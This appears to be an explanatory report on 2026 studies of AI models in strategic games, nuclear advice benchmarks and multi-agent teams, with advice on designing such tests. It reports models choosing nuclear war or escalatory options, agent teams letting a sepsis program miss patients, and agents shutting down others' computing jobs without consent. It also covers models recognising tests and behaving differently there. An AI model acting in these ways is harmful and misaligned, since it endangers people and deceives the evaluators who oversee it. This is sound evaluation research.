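Gemini usually strikes in the prisoner's dilemma and cooperates in the stag hunt, as you would expect from the incentives. GPT-5.2 does the reverse, so a designer can't predict a model's behaviour from the payoffs alone. A model's behaviour in one test also doesn't predict its behaviour in another. Gemini 3 Flash avoids a crash in chicken 91 per cent of the time, but it deliberately chose all-out nuclear war in the tournament.

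Wording changes the scores a good deal. Adding the payoffs as numbers to the prisoner's dilemma and chicken stories lowered the scores by about 11 points on average. When the researchers removed the story from the prisoner's dilemma and left only the numbers, models chose to strike 91 per cent of the time. In games where two players only need to pick the same option, putting the options in random order lowered the scores by 10.5 points, because many models pick whichever option comes first.

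The researchers also added institutions to the scenarios. A trusted mediator that privately recommends a move to each side raised the average score by 31 points, from 62 per cent, while binding contracts raised it by 3 points. In chicken, mutual crashes rose from 6 per cent to 38 per cent with contracts and to 26 per cent with messages, because models that predicted the other driver would swerve often drove straight on. The theory predicts this result for chicken, where the motive for striking is greed.

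Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) describes a nuclear policy benchmark that the company built with the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington. The benchmark has 151 scenarios in which a model must give advice, and eight models gave about 380,000 answers. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), 76 scenarios concern escalation, 25 concern acquiring nuclear weapons, 25 concern preventing their spread, and 25 concern arms control. The scenarios draw partly on published research and records of past international crises.

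In the escalation scenarios, some models recommended an escalatory nuclear option about 23 per cent of the time and others about 8 per cent. When Scale AI asked each question five times, models gave the same answer every time for only 43 per cent of questions on average, ranging from 25 per cent for the least consistent model to 72 per cent for the most consistent. Models chose a nuclear option in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Adding sentences that pushed towards a nuclear strike changed this rate by at most about 8 percentage points, and the effect was statistically significant for only three of the eight models.

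The difference between countries could be a bias or a sensible reading of North Korea's weaker position. It could also come from the model role-playing as one of North Korea's own advisers. Scale AI does not claim to know which explanation is right.

These rates are for single decisions, while the tournament's much higher rate of 95 per cent is for whole games, which averaged about 31 decisions, counting both sides. If each decision had a 10 per cent chance of being nuclear, independently of the others, the chance of at least one nuclear decision in a game would be 96 per cent. Decisions in a crisis aren't independent, and the two studies define a nuclear option slightly differently. Still, anyone who sees a low rate in a test of single decisions should ask how many such decisions the system will make.

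### When nobody in the team is responsible

Arrangements for coexistence also depend on agents noticing a danger and acting on it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents that do this when working alone still do it in a team. All the agents ran on Claude models from Anthropic and worked towards a shared goal, so hostility between them was not a factor.

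In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient. It was impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings. Srinivasan and colleagues compared one agent with a team of eight programmers and a manager.

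Programs written by teams caught fewer cases. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share caught fell by 59 percentage points. It fell by about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and by 5 or less with two weaker models. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. Testing a model alone, or a team on one task, is therefore a poor guide to how a team will do on another task.

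Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to others. Team members ran the whole program less often than single agents did, so they noticed fewer missed patients, and they were less likely to fix the fault when they noticed it. Across all five models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team. The gap shrank to 4 points once the researchers controlled for whether anyone had tested the program, found the harm and tried to repair it. The same explanation worked less well for the news task.

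| Change to the team | Gain in the sepsis score |
|---|---|
| Group chat | 13 points, not statistically significant |
| Written safety specification | 15 points |
| One agent in charge of safety | 26 points |
| Specification and safety lead together | 32 points |

Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. The safety lead could change any part of the program, whoever had written it. The specification seems to have worked instead by making each agent more cautious about its own part. An arrangement between states or companies should therefore name the party that must act on a warning and give it the power to do so. That is harder among rivals, since any party with such power could abuse it.

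### Agents with different users

Agents that share a goal can at least accept a leader. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that serve different people and compete for something they all need. It compared giving each user a separate agent with having a single coordinator serve everyone. These are the averages for two Claude models when the separate agents could message each other.

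| Shared resource | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: separate agents | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget, share of best possible value | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for software changes, share of best possible value | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar, urgent patients booked in time and displaced ones rebooked | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

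In a fourth setting, which involved group orders and travel bookings, the coordinator honoured a user's particular request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

Agents in larger teams were less likely to act. When the number of researchers sharing the computing budget rose from four to sixteen, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 per cent for Sonnet 5 and from 82 to 25 per cent for GPT-5.6-sol.

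The computing budget also let agents attack each other in a limited way, because each could shut down or shrink another's jobs. GPT and Qwen agents did this without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times a session, depending on the model. Sonnet 5 did it about once every two sessions, and Opus 5 never did. Sessions with such interference usually produced more total value than those without it in the same scenario, perhaps because the jobs that agents stopped were worth less. A test that scores only the group's total would therefore count these attacks as a success. Tests should also record who attacked whom and what the victim lost.

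Being able to send messages did not reliably help the agents. In the clinic, agents that could not message each other, but could still read shared notes and the calendar, did as well as agents that could message, or better, for four of the five models. In the group bookings, the agent that made the booking had nearly always been sent the relevant request, but had it in view when booking only about half to two thirds of the time. With a check that stopped agents from booking until they had read their messages, 73 per cent of Opus 5's failed sessions succeeded when rerun, compared with 46 per cent without the check. A hotline between states needs the same safeguard, because a warning is useless if the other side acts before reading it.

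Paliskara and colleagues found fixes for every setting, but no fix worked in all of them. A lead agent helped with the computing budget, and clear instructions raised Opus 5's clinic score from 71 to 95 per cent, above the coordinator's score. Letting only a lead agent make the group booking did no better than running the session again. The researchers point out that when agents from different owners meet, nobody may be able to appoint a lead. Rival states and companies usually have nobody who can appoint one.

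Similar agents can also do badly as a group because they reason alike. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) put people and AI agents on congested roads and gave them all the same warning about what other drivers would do. Agents running on the same model tended to respond alike, which raised everyone's travel costs. Mixed groups did better overall than groups of agents alone, but in one group with a high share of agents, people's travel cost averaged 44 minutes and the agents' averaged 80. An early warning sent to many copies of one system could likewise trigger many identical reactions, including attacks.

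### How to run a better test

A good test changes one feature while keeping the others the same. Suppose a researcher varies whether players have a goal of winning, whether they face a deadline and whether they choose from a menu. Combining these features gives eight versions of the game. Running each version 16 times gives 128 games, with each feature present in 64 and absent from 64. If a feature raises the rate of nuclear use from 10 to 30 per cent, a comparison of this size should detect it about four times in five. The researcher has to run the same story with and without the deadline, which did not happen in the tournament.

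The payoffs also need to vary. Two players who keep the peace should both do well, and in some versions every attacker should face certain retaliation. The researcher can then lower the chance of retaliation step by step and see whether strikes become more common where the theory predicts they will. If a model strikes just as often when retaliation is certain as when it is unlikely, a rival's assured ability to strike back won't restrain it.

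Scale AI recommends repeating every question, shuffling the order of the options, varying the country and the wording, and checking whether the options leave out answers that models would otherwise give. It also advises reporting each scenario separately, since an average can hide a few very dangerous ones.

Researchers should test two agents first, then three, eight or sixteen, because the shared-budget results got worse as teams grew. The computation needed rises quickly. One run through 74 of the scenarios that Paliskara and colleagues used takes a team of Opus 5 agents about 3.4 billion tokens, the word fragments that models process. Researchers could use short games to find the conditions that matter, then test large groups only under those conditions. They should also mix models from different companies. In *GT-HarmBench*, scores were 6 points lower on average when different models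 played each other than when each model played itself.

Researchers can use human players as a baseline for models. In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues had language models and national security experts play the same wargame about a crisis between the United States and China, and the models were significantly more aggressive. But League and Dawson warn that wargames push human players towards action too, so a model would not be safe just because it matched them. The laboratory first-strike games with rockets and red buttons are also useful, because their rules are simple and results from people already exist. A model may have read about those experiments, so researchers should keep the payoffs but change the story.

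A model that recognises a test may behave better, or more recklessly, than it would in real use. *GT-HarmBench* used another model to search the written reasoning of ten models for signs that they had recognised a test. It found such signs in 0.34 per cent of cases on average, and in no more than 2 per cent for any model. But a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. Researchers can therefore also present the same decision in versions that look more and less like a test, such as a numbered puzzle and a series of ordinary messages and reports. If the model's choices differ, researchers should rely on the version closest to real use, and should not assume that the difference will disappear when the weapons are real.
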